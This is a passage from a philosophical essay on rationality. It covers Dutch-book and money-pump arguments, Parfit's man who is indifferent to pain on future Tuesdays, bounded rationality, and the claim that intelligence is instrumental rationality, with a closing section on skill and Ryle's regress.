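She loses at least 10p whatever happens, or at least a tenth of the stake if the bets are larger, because her two probabilities are inconsistent. A can be true with or without B, so its probability must equal the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. If "A and B" has a probability of 0.4 and A has only 0.3, then "A without B" would need a probability of −0.1, which is impossible.

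The example is an instance of a theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, whenever someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The philosopher Hájek, in his own *Dutch Book Arguments*, stresses that the argument also needs the converse theorem, that prices which obey the rules allow no such set of bets. Otherwise, obeying the rules might have no advantage. He points out that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but this is no reason to keep it, because everyone who keeps it will die too.

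The main objection is that the industrialist can refuse to bet. Few people meet a bookmaker who knows their probabilities and wants to exploit them. Hájek compares the mere possibility of such a loss to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice, which is hardly a reason never to go there. Besides, a bookmaker who took the opposite side of both bets would guarantee her a profit of at least 10p. Even if her probabilities were sure to cost her money, that might be only a practical drawback. In an example Hájek takes from David Christensen, a "Bayesian Thought Police" tortures everyone who breaks the rules of probability. Breaking them would then be unwise, but the threat of torture would not show any fault in the beliefs themselves.

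Defenders such as Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt, following Ramsey, reply that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency that already existed. A bet on A pays out whenever a bet on "A and B" does, and it also pays out if the price of tin rises without a profit. Yet the industrialist values the bet on A less, which would be a mistake even if nobody were offering bets.

This reply is convincing for her two bets, but it doesn't cover every case. The rules of probability require certainty about all logical truths, and in some versions about all necessary truths. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and is only fairly confident that it's true, is therefore open to a guaranteed loss. But according to the encyclopedia, she need not be valuing one thing in two ways, and moderate confidence seems sensible given what she knows. Hájek says the argument sets an ideal for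 agents who know all of logic, which no human does.

### Coherent preferences

The industrialist has a free hour and judges how to spend it by money, interest and exercise. Making tin earns her the most, history earns her a small fee for articles, and tennis costs her court fees. History interests her most, then tennis, then tin-making. Tennis is the best exercise, then tin-making, which involves walking round the works, then history. Between any two activities, she prefers the one that is better in at least two of these respects. So she prefers history to tennis, tin-making to history, and tennis to tin-making. Each preference looks reasonable, but together they form a cycle. Gustafsson (2022) mentions an example with the same structure in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

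Suppose she has booked an hour of tennis and would pay £1 to swap any activity for one she prefers. A dealer offers her an hour of history in exchange for the tennis, and she pays £1. He then offers tin-making for the history, and she pays another £1. Finally, he offers tennis for the tin-making, and she pays a third. She has the same hour of tennis she started with and is £3 poorer, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

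Many critics have objected that a person with foresight would not fall for this. If the industrialist knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards. She knows she would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave her with tennis and less money. She prefers history to that, so she will refuse the second offer, having paid only £1 for the history. She has not been cheated, since she paid for something she prefers. If she doesn't know about the later offers, the dealer profits from his extra knowledge, and losing to someone who knows more need not be irrational.

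Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) reply with a different series of offers in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The industrialist again starts with an hour of tennis and knows every offer in advance, but now the dealing ends as soon as she accepts one. The dealer first offers to let her keep the tennis if she pays £1. If she refuses, he offers her tin-making for the tennis at no charge. If she refuses that too, he offers her history for the tennis, also at no charge.

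She reasons backwards again. At the third offer she would take the history, since she prefers it to tennis. So at the second offer she would really be choosing between tin-making and history, and she would take the tin-making. That makes the first offer a choice between tin-making and tennis at a cost of £1. She prefers the tennis even at that price, so she pays. But she could have kept the tennis for free by refusing all three offers. The foresight that protected her from the first scheme makes her vulnerable to this one.

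An earlier scheme also worked against people with foresight, but it relied on the doubtful assumption that they would trust themselves to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. The newer scheme doesn't need this assumption because every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the dealing. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that a longer version, in which prices rise one cent at a time, could cost someone a million dollars.

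If she decided beforehand to refuse every offer, she would have to turn down history at the third offer, even though it would be free and she prefers it to tennis. The plan would save her money only by stopping her from acting on her preferences, so it hardly shows that nothing is wrong with them.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) objects more broadly that both arguments fail because they condemn attitudes for the choices they lead to. But we can again fault the industrialist's preferences without a dealer, because if she had to choose one of the three activities for Saturday, she would prefer another to whichever she chose.

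### Parfit's man and pain on future Tuesdays

Coherence does not rule out bizarre goals. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that rationality requires more than coherence, using the example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would rather have an agonising operation on Tuesday than a milder one on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. His preference does not rest on a false belief. He knows that the pain will be just as bad on Tuesday, that he will feel it, and that the days of the week are only a convention.

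Parfit argues against the theory that all our reasons depend on what we want. If that theory were true, the man could have no reason to prefer Wednesday, provided his desires were coherent. But Parfit argues that his preference for Tuesday is plainly irrational, because a pain being on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less, so the theory must be false. The crucial premise is that the preference is irrational, and the main support for it is how the example strikes us.

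The man's preferences are coherent on each day, but they conflict between days. On Monday he would pay to exchange the milder operation for the agonising one, and on Tuesday he would pay to change back. A dealer could take a fee both times, unless the man saw the second exchange coming. A defender of the theory might point to this conflict as a form of incoherence. According to Hájek, though, Christensen denies that someone must be irrational if his evaluations at different times conflict, since a husband and wife can disagree without either being irrational. If Christensen is right, the man's changes of preference are inconvenient but don't explain what is wrong with him.

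Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume can call Parfit's man odd and imprudent without calling him irrational. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume held that a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. He added that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater good. Parfit's man has no relevant false beliefs, and booking the surgery for Tuesday is an effective way to avoid pain on Wednesday.

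The philosopher Philippa Foot argued similarly that a man who sees no reason to be moral may be a villain, but is irrational only if he defeats his own purposes. Worsnip replies that Foot uses "irrational" in two senses. The villain need not be incoherent, but he might still be responding badly to the reasons there are. Parfit could reply in the same way, since he objects that the date of a pain is no reason to discount it. But this won't persuade someone who thinks that all reasons come from our desires, because on that view the man who discounts the pain has missed no further reason.

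Sharon Street defends the man by asking what he would be like, and she distinguishes two versions of him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a blog post, considers both. In the first, his indifference vanishes when Tuesday begins, so his earlier self has plotted against his Tuesday self, who will try to get out of the operation. It is almost as though a new person took over his body every Tuesday, which makes it unclear whether the earlier self is irrational or is wronging someone else.

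In the second version, which Street calls Indy, the man is still indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes. He feels it but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be from the pain of hot coals. If he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, then Tuesday is a sensible day for an operation.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Indy is no longer the man Parfit imagined. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. His preference may therefore depend on how the pain feels rather than on the date. To test this, the post offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would make him experience the suffering fully, if necessary by convincing him on Tuesday that it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself.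 If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

This shows that Indy's detachment can't justify true indifference to Tuesdays. It doesn't prove that such indifference is irrational, because the case against the original man still depends on how his choice strikes us. A Humean can accept that the choice appalls us and say that we are merely reacting to desires very different from our own. But the Humean must then say the same about every preference, including a coherent preference for a lifetime of agony over a moment's boredom, and many people will find that harder to believe than Parfit's conclusion.

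### Irrational and arational

If Hume is right, the man's preference is arational, meaning that the standards of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a headache. An irrational attitude is subject to those standards but fails to meet them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that standards of coherence apply only to attitudes that respond to judgement, such as beliefs and intentions. Perceptions don't respond to judgement. In a familiar illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards. They still look unequal after you measure them. This perception isn't irrational, but it would be irrational to keep believing that the lines were unequal once you had measured them.

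Parfit and Hume disagree partly about whether final goals are more like beliefs, which can be rational or irrational, or more like headaches, which can be neither. Parfit's man could presumably reconsider his attitude to Tuesdays as he could a belief, which is some reason to think that rational standards apply to that attitude. A Humean would answer that he can reconsider it only in light of other things he wants. If final goals are arational, having repellent goals neither violates nor meets a standard of rationality.

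Some agents are hard to classify. A newborn who cries at a bath is not irrational, but an adult who refuses to wash because of a groundless fear of water may be. At some point in between, a child begins to have beliefs and plans that she can correct, but any exact date for this change would be arbitrary.

### Rationality for limited minds

Full coherence is beyond any human being. Suppose someone has beliefs involving 100 simple statements, each either true or false. There are 2^100 possible combinations, and checking her beliefs against all of them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Quicker methods exist for many sets of beliefs, but nobody can find every hidden inconsistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be hopeless, and even counterproductive, for most people to try to remove inconsistencies that result from missing subtle logical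 truths. It also mentions the view that an incoherent person can still be rational if she has managed her opinions as well as her goals and limitations allow.

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced bounded rationality, the idea of judging agents by what they can do with limited time, information and computing power. He thought that people usually decide what would be good enough and take the first option that qualifies, rather than look for the best one. He called this satisficing. If the industrialist needs a foreman, for example, interviewing everyone in the county would leave the works idle for months, so it makes more sense to hire the first candidate who can manage a furnace and a crew. She can lower her standard if nobody suitable turns up, or raise it if the first few candidates are excellent.

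The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that simple rules can be more accurate than elaborate calculation. You can use one of his rules, take-the-best, to judge which of two things is greater, such as which of two cities has more people. You begin with the most reliable clue, which might be whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, you choose that city and ignore everything else. If the clue doesn't separate them, you go on to the next most reliable one. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 sets of data. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent, although take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per judgement and regression used 7.7. Regression did worse because its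 weights partly reflected chance patterns in the cases used to set them. The advantage of take-the-best is small, and the rule will do badly where many weak clues together outweigh a strong one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, working with Devika Subramanian, made the idea precise. They call an agent bounded optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program that the same hardware could run in the same environment. The definition covers the agent's whole way of making decisions, including the time it takes. Suppose that the industrialist has an hour to price 60 orders. A full calculation takes ten minutes and earns £10 an order, while a rule of thumb takes one minute and earns £8. In that hour she can earn £60 by fully calculating six orders, or £480 by using the rule of thumb on all 60. If she could do the full calculation in a second, she would earn £600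 by using it on every order, so the best method depends on the abilities of the person using it.

Bounded optimality is an incomplete account of being reasonable. It takes an agent's goals as given, so Parfit's man could be bounded optimal and still choose agony on Tuesdays. It is also very demanding, since no person has the best program a human brain could run. We usually call people reasonable if they use their abilities with ordinary care.

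Someone of modest ability can respond well to evidence and hold coherent beliefs. Suppose a lock-keeper who can do few things, and knows it, hears that shares in the canal company are a bargain. He can't read a balance sheet, so buying the shares on a hunch would be unreasonable. But if he admits that he can't tell whether they are a bargain and asks someone who can, he responds to his evidence as well as a financier would, though he knows far less about shares. His limitations don't make him less coherent either. A person with ten beliefs has 45 pairs that could conflict, while a person with a thousand has 499,500, so an industrialist with wider interests has more opportunities to contradict herself.

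Rationality still requires some ability. A man who couldn't see that "I never overcook eggs" conflicts with "I overcooked the eggs" would not be reasonable, however hard he tried. An honest mistake that someone isn't clever enough to notice is a harder case. The baseball fan who overrates her evidence is not substantively rational, even though she doesn't realise she is overrating it. The lock-keeper may also be less than fully rational if he makes similar mistakes about the weather or the water level and doesn't realise that these judgements are beyond him. But he would only need better judgement about weather and water to correct this, and he could gain that without learning to play tennis, interpret a document or run a tin works.

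## The argument that intelligence is instrumental rationality

Of the various kinds of rationality, the instrumental kind has the best claim to be the same thing as intelligence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. Achieving goals reliably consists in choosing suitable means to them.
3. Choosing suitable means to one's goals is instrumental rationality.
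4. So intelligence is instrumental rationality across a wide range of environments.

The first premise is the definition that Legg and Hutter turned into a formula. The premise about suitable means is plausible because it is hard to see what else could explain steady success. If the industrialist prospers in tin, then copper, then baking, and neither luck nor other people's help explains it, she must keep finding actions that achieve her goals.

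The words "consists in" matter because if achieving goals only required suitable means, it would follow that intelligent agents are instrumentally rational, but not that intelligence is instrumental rationality. Similarly, winning at tennis requires getting the ball over the net, but the two are not the same thing.

"Suitable" is ambiguous, though, because it can mean suitable given the agent's beliefs or suitable in fact. Suppose a man wants to cure his cough and sleeps with a potato in his sock because he believes that will work. By the usual definition he is instrumentally rational, since his means are suitable given his beliefs, but he will still have the cough. To achieve goals reliably, an agent needs means that actually work, and so needs mostly accurate beliefs about what works. The argument therefore requires a broad notion of instrumental rationality that includes skill at finding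 out how the world is, and its defenders generally supply one.

### Who identifies the two

In his paper on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality", which he explains as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Because this definition includes prediction, the man with the potato would not count as very intelligent.

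Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" on its own because some philosophers take it to include more than skill, such as the sensitivity to "objective reason" that Parfit's man may lack. He reasons similarly about morality. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by, an agent that couldn't grasp them could still be faultless at working out how to get what it wants. He prefers the narrower notion because he wants to predict what different kinds of system would do, and that depends partly on how skilled they are at pursuing their goals, whether or not those goals are good.

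So Bostrom doesn't support the claim that intelligent agents are rational in the full sense. He even qualifies the narrower claim that they are instrumentally rational, remarking in brackets that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". For example, it might design bridges better than any human engineer but negotiate badly with clients. Intelligence could still be the same thing as instrumental rationality if both come in degrees, since an agent can have an enormous amount of either without having all of it. But the qualification does mean that we can't infer from an agent's great intelligence that it will choose well in a particular domain.

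Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a version of Bostrom's thesis and thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations. He would rather say "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality", and keeps the old word only because everyone uses it. He cares whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, whatever goes on inside it. He also judges what an agent's goals are by its behavior. If an agent ends up making ice cream wherever it starts from, we can assume ice cream is among its goals.

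The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use the same idea throughout the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the part titled *What Is AI?*, they say that some researchers measure intelligence by likeness to humans, while others prefer an "abstract, formal definition of intelligence called rationality". A rational agent, in their sense, acts to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when it is uncertain. An agent can do this without reasoning. Someone who touches a hot stove and recoils acts rationally, because the reflex usually works better than a slower action taken after careful thought.

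Their chapter *Intelligent Agents* has a fuller definition. A rational agent selects the action that it can expect to score highest on a given measure of success, based on what it knew beforehand, what it has perceived so far and which actions it can perform. The chapter's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. It earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. If both squares start dirty, it sucks, moves and sucks again, and it ends with 1,998 points. No agent could do better, so it is rational, even though it keeps moving between the squares to no purpose after both are clean. If it also lost a point for each move, the same behaviour would be irrational, because its 998 moves would cut its score to 1,000, while a cleaner that stopped moving once both squares were clean would score 1,997.

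Nobody would call the vacuum cleaner generally intelligent, even under the scoring rule that makes it perfectly rational. Coelho Mollo calls such narrow competence "pointillist" rationality and gives the Go program AlphaGo and Deep Blue as examples. The argument's conclusion has to include "across a wide range of environments" because the vacuum cleaner would otherwise be a counterexample.

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, takes intelligence to be "the ability to act successfully" and says that economists call the same thing rationality. He adds that no finite machine can always find the best action, even in chess, which is why he proposed bounded optimality. According to Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientist Jon Doyle had already proposed in 1983 to define artificial intelligence as the computational study of rational behaviour.

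Müller and Cannon distinguish general intelligence from instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. Häggström replies that he can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. Until someone produces a clear counterexample, he says, "it makes sense to view all intelligence as instrumental intelligence".

This argument moves too quickly from what intelligence is useful for to what it is. Good eyesight also serves nearly any goal, but it isn't a kind of means-end reasoning. Counterexamples may also be hard to find whether or not the claim is true, because one can always describe a mental achievement as something the person wanted. For example, a reader who idly notices a mistake in a magazine's proof has used her intelligence, apparently not as a means to anything. Häggström could answer that she wanted to know whether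 the proof was right.

### A plan left in a drawer

Suppose the industrialist designs a new flue for her furnace. It would cost £100 to build and save £400 of coal a year. She wants the savings, is sure the flue would work, and has the money. But she leaves the plan in a drawer for five years, which costs her £1,900.

She is clearly both good at planning and irrational about the flue. Bostrom's definition mentions only skill, so the episode doesn't count against her intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula scores what an agent does, so a plan she never carries out scores the same as no plan. The two definitions, which people treat as interchangeable, therefore give different results in her case.

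In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block considers a similar problem for behavioural definitions of intelligence. On one such definition, intelligence, at least in conversation, is a disposition to give sensible replies. But a paralysed person lacks this disposition, as does someone who has decided that seeming stupid is to her advantage, and both may be highly intelligent. Block therefore replaces "disposition" with "capacity", meaning roughly what the person would do if she had the right motives and working muscles. By that standard, the industrialist is still intelligent even though the plan goes unused.

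If we understand instrumental rationality as a requirement, a person meets it only by taking the means she believes necessary to her ends. Being able to take them isn't enough, just as being able to keep a promise isn't the same as keeping it. The argument that intelligence is instrumental rationality therefore shifts from an ability in its first premise to the exercise of that ability in its third.

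A defender can use "instrumental rationality" to name an ability, as "intelligence" does. One neglected flue would then not show that someone lacks it, since people don't always use their abilities. The harder case is someone who plans brilliantly but never acts on her plans. If she lacks the ability to follow through, she is to that extent less intelligent, which makes weakness of will a form of stupidity. That seems wrong, since some procrastinators are brilliant. If she has the ability but never uses it, then someone who has never taken the means to her ends could be perfectly rational.

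A very broad notion of ability also includes agents that nobody would want to call rational. Russell and Subramanian describe programs that are "calculatively rational", which means they eventually return what would have been the right choice when they began. A chess program of this kind can in principle find the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long. Russell and Subramanian call the behaviour of such systems absurdly far from rational, so they at least would not accept bare capacity as enough for rationality.

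### A good bet that loses

The industrialist pays £40 for a ticket with a 75 per cent chance of paying £100. Her brother pays the same for a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of paying £100. On average her bet gains £35 (0.75 × £100 − £40) and his loses £30 (0.10 × £100 − £40). But there is a 1 in 40 chance that her ticket loses and his wins, leaving her £40 poorer and him £60 richer. He would then have done better than she did, even though her choice was sound and his was foolish.

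Russell and Norvig distinguish rationality, which maximises expected performance, from perfection, which maximises actual performance. In their example, a man sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées and, as there is no traffic, starts to cross. A cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet crushes him. They suggest that he was not irrational to cross. But a man who steps into a busy road without looking is irrational even if he saw no lorry, because looking would have improved the result he could expect.

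All this is consistent with the argument for identity, which is about achieving goals reliably. If the industrialist and her brother each buy ten such tickets, and the draws are independent, the chance that he comes out ahead of her is about 1 in 9,000. But a defender of the argument has to say whose probabilities count. If the brother was convinced that his ticket had a 90 per cent chance of winning, he expected to gain £50, and buying it was a suitable means given what he believed, but it was still not an intelligent purchase. Russell and Norvig judge an agent by the evidence it has and any knowledge it started with, and a defender should do the same.

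Requiring reliability doesn't rule out every kind of undeserved success. Guan's student thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, describes a woman called Mary who refuses to sell her house because she believes that things she loves will go up in value. The neighbourhood booms, and her wealth grows faster than a talented entrepreneur's. Guan suggests that the best reply is to judge agents over many different tests rather than by single actions. Mary's rule would presumably do badly if she applied it to other things she loves, such as her favourite hat. This is a good reply, and it shows why breadth belongs in the argument, since a bad method is much more likely to succeed in one environment than in a hundred.

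Guan also gives a case that points the other way. Peter doesn't know Pythagoras's theorem and has to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 cm and 4 cm. He draws the triangle carefully, measures it, and gets 5 cm. Once someone teaches him the theorem, he can solve the same problem in under ten seconds. His brain could have run the quicker method all along, so his first attempt wasn't the best it could do, but it was clever of him to think of drawing. The case is a problem for anyone who equates intelligence with using the best program one's brain could run. It doesn't undermine the argument as stated above, because drawing was a suitable means for someone who didn't know the theorem.

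### Block's machine

Block imagines a machine that succeeds on every test without, apparently, choosing anything. It can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Since English has a finite number of words, people could type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time. A huge team of programmers lists every string in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the questioner's next remark, it finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them, continuing this way until the hour is up.

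The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Wider testing wouldn't reveal this. Block argues that an intelligent creature's senses could distinguish only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time, so a big enough table could run a robot that behaved as intelligently as a person in every situation.

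One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Coelho Mollo, who characterises intelligence by behaviour, answers that his characterisation is a working tool for scientists and may fail in contrived cases that the laws of nature rule out. That reply is reasonable for a working tool, but it doesn't help someone who holds that intelligence and instrumental rationality are the same property, since that claim has to hold for every possible agent.

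Another objection is that Block has invented a new meaning for "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. He answers with the example of Jones, who seems to be a genius when he plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. When we learn this, we stop taking his games as evidence of intelligence, without changing what the word means. The example is convincing about what counts as evidence of intelligence, but it is less clear that it settles what intelligence is, because Jones would soon be in trouble against a single opponent and the machine never would be. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a behavioural definition could exclude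 the machine after all.

We usually recognise a stored routine because it breaks down. Russell and Norvig describe a wasp, the sphex, that drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will repeat this dozens of times if the entomologist keeps moving the caterpillar. Block's table has an entry for every interruption, so its behaviour never provides this sort of evidence.

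But Block's machine counts against equating intelligence with instrumental rationality only if it has one and lacks the other. Russell and Norvig discuss an agent that looks up each action in a table. A table for chess alone would need at least 10^150 entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. They reject the design as hopeless in practice but grant that it "does do what we want". For them, an agent is rational if it takes the right action for every possible history of inputs, however it arrives at that action. Block's machine is rational by that standard if success is measured by sensible conversation, and it is also intelligent by Armstrong's standard. If we judge the machine by its internal processing, as Block does, it isn't intelligent, and it is hard to see how it could be rational either, since it never selects a reply as a means to anything.

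| | Rationality judged by behaviour | Rationality judged by inner process |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence judged by behaviour** | The machine has both | Intelligent but not rational |
| **Intelligence judged by inner process** | Rational but not intelligent | The machine has neither |

Intelligence and instrumental rationality can still be identical if one judges both in the same way. Many people don't, because psychologists, unlike economists, usually tie rationality to deliberation. A psychologist who measured intelligence by test scores and rationality by the quality of people's deliberation would find the machine intelligent but not rational. A defender of the identity would need a reason to reject that practice other than its conflict with the identity.

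### Excellent at everything but choosing between them

Suppose again that the industrialist's preferences among tennis, history and tin-making run in a circle, but that she is superb at all three. Anyone who tested her on each activity separately would find that she achieved every goal. But whichever activity she picks on a free Saturday, she would rather do one of the others. She seems to be highly intelligent and to have no sensible way of pursuing her goals taken together.

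The natural reply is that dividing effort between activities is itself a domain. She is bad at it, so her intelligence is not fully general, and this same weakness makes her less instrumentally rational.

Deciding how to divide one's thinking and time is certainly a skill. Russell notes that a chess program can look ahead along billions of lines of play, while a human player seems to consider a few dozen. Much of the human's ability lies in knowing which lines are worth thinking about. He calls the general method rational meta-reasoning, which means doing whatever thinking will improve the final decision fastest. People divide their working hours in the same way. Suppose an industrialist has ten spare hours a week and wants only money. Her first six hours at the factory earn £20 each, and any further hours there earn £5 each. Writing historical articles earns £8 an hour. Ten hours at the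 factory would earn £140, while six hours there and four of writing would earn £152, the most she can make.

Deciding how to divide the week also takes time. If she simply split it in half, she would earn £140. If she spent one hour finding the best division, she would have nine hours left and earn £144. If she spent two, she would earn £136, which is less than if she had simply split the week in half. She could also spend time deciding whether to look for the best division at all. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than the original problem, which is why bounded optimality applies to whole programs. So the skill of allocation has to consist partly of good habits, because it can't be a separate process that works out the best use of every minute.

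None of this addresses the industrialist's main problem, however. In the example about money, she has a single measure for comparing ways to divide her time, but her circular preferences give her no such measure. She can still solve any allocation problem that comes with a standard of success. If someone offered her a prize for earning the most money in a month, or for becoming the fittest, she might divide her hours perfectly.

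The phrase "achieve goals" in the argument for identity obscures the difference between achieving goals that someone else sets and achieving one's own. People who measure general intelligence usually set the goals. Russell and Norvig likewise say that the right thing for a rational agent to do "is defined by the objective that we provide". Instrumental rationality, as philosophers discuss it, concerns goals the agent already has. An agent could be excellent at pursuing any goal that someone sets her but hopeless at pursuing her own, because her own goals conflict.

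A defender could insist that handling one's own goals is a domain like any other, whatever standard applies to it. The industrialist would then fail in a domain, but it is only one among very many, and Bostrom allows that even a superintelligent agent may fall short in some. However intelligent she is, she could still be incoherent about how to spend her life. The reply preserves the identity but makes it much less interesting, since being highly intelligent would not guarantee even this much rationality about what one cares about most.

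### Whether the identity is true by definition

A defender who accepts all of these replies can still claim that intelligence is instrumental rationality. But "instrumental rationality" then means an ability that the agent may never use, to pursue goals that someone else may have set, judged by whatever standard the defender also applies to intelligence. This is very nearly the definition of general intelligence that the argument started with. No possible agent could have one without the other, because the two terms now mean the same thing.

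Definitions can still be good or bad for a purpose. Russell and Subramanian say that a field should study a property that designers can prove their systems have and that people want in practice. Russell and Norvig make a similar case for the rational agent. Its standard of success is mathematically exact, so researchers can often derive a design that meets it, which is largely impossible if the aim is to imitate human thought. The drawback, they say, is that somebody has to specify the objective completely, because a self-driving car whose only objective was safety, for example, would never leave the garage.

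These are good reasons for engineers to use the word "rational" in this way, but they are not evidence about rationality in any other sense. Physicists define work as force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, so a porter who holds a trunk still for an hour does no work on it. This definition is useful in physics, but it doesn't show that the porter hasn't worked in the ordinary sense. Likewise, Parfit's man may be perfectly rational in the textbook's sense, and this has no bearing on whether it is reasonable to choose agony on a Tuesday.

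A more modest claim is that people who are good at achieving many kinds of goals usually take suitable means to their own goals. The woman with the plan in her drawer is only one exception to it. The claim is not true by definition, so testing it would require observing how capable people behave.

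## Whether skill in tennis, history or tin production involves reasoning

How much success shows about a person's rationality depends on the task. A tennis player returning a serve has almost no time to think, whereas a historian interpreting a document spends nearly all of the time thinking. Running a tin works takes manual skill, knowledge of cause and effect, and planning.

### Returning a serve

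A player facing a 200 km/h serve has less than 600 milliseconds to return it, according to Mecheri, Laffaye and colleagues (2019), in *Relationship between Split-Step Timing and Leg Stiffness in World-Class Tennis Players*. They filmed 22 world-class players returning fast first serves. As the server hit the ball, the players made a small hop, landing about 150 milliseconds later. Their rackets started towards the ball after 187 milliseconds on average, and the senior players' feet after 266. If they reacted as quickly to a 200 km/h serve, they would have about 400 milliseconds left once the racket moved.

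Nobody can weigh up the options in words in that time. But the stroke isn't just a reflex, and experts are not consistently faster than novices at simple reaction tests such as pressing a key. Top professionals don't usually guess early. They moved sideways before the server hit the ball on fewer than 10 per cent of first serves, and waiting lets them see the start of the ball's flight. Among ten of the men, those with stiffer legs, which help a player to push off explosively, tended to step sideways later. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense. Players who can move quickly have time to wait for better evidence, although they presumably never worked this out.

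Tennis players reason between points. Vernon, Farrow and Reid (2018), in *Returning Serve in Tennis*, interviewed eight current and former professionals, who have about 30 seconds from one point to the next. The players described considering the score, the wind and the server's favourite serve, and revising their expectations during the match. Once the server hits the ball, its flight overrides these expectations. The players may also overrate their own reasoning, because in match data from a later thesis by Vernon, such background information played a smaller role than their accounts suggest. They also described one type of returner who responds only to the serve itself and ignores background information. So a player can return serves well with very little deliberate reasoning.

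### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that an infinite regress follows from the view that an action is intelligent because the agent first considers a rule or a fact and then applies it. The view is appealing because it explains how a skilled tennis return differs from a lucky swing, since only the skilled return would involve hidden reasoning.

People can consider rules intelligently or stupidly. A tennis player returning serve might remember the rule "shorten your backswing" just when a slow ball calls for a full one. If every intelligent act required first considering a rule intelligently, then considering that rule would require first considering another, and so on, and she would never hit the ball. So some acts must be intelligent without any thinking beforehand. Ryle concluded that reasoning is only one kind of rational behaviour.

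Ryle described a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every maxim he knows. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he can't see which maxim suits the position. The same problem arises in reasoning. Ryle imagined a pupil who understands the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises won't help, because he lacks the ability to draw an inference. If Ryle is right, even a historian's most explicit reasoning depends on a skill that she can't fully replace with rules.

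The usual reply is that people can use knowledge without stopping to consider it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Carl Ginet's example of someone who leaves a room by turning the doorknob. She turns it because she knows that this opens the door, but she doesn't think about it. Her knowledge guides her without an earlier act of thought, so the regress never starts. Brian Weatherson has tried to revive the regress by pointing out that applying the right knowledge can itself be intelligent even when it isn't deliberate, as when a driver remembers to check her blind spot. That intelligence would again need an explanation.

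Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue in *Knowing How* that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Roughly, someone knows how to return a serve if she knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to return a serve. One objection is that a non-swimmer can watch a swimmer, learn from her instructor that this is a way she could swim, and still sink. Defenders answer that she doesn't know this fact in the practical way that guides a swimmer's movements. Critics find this practical way of knowing obscure, and some suspect that it is just the ability under another name. Carlotta Pavese makes it clearer by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out. But then only someone who can swim can have this knowledge, which concedes much of what Ryle wanted.

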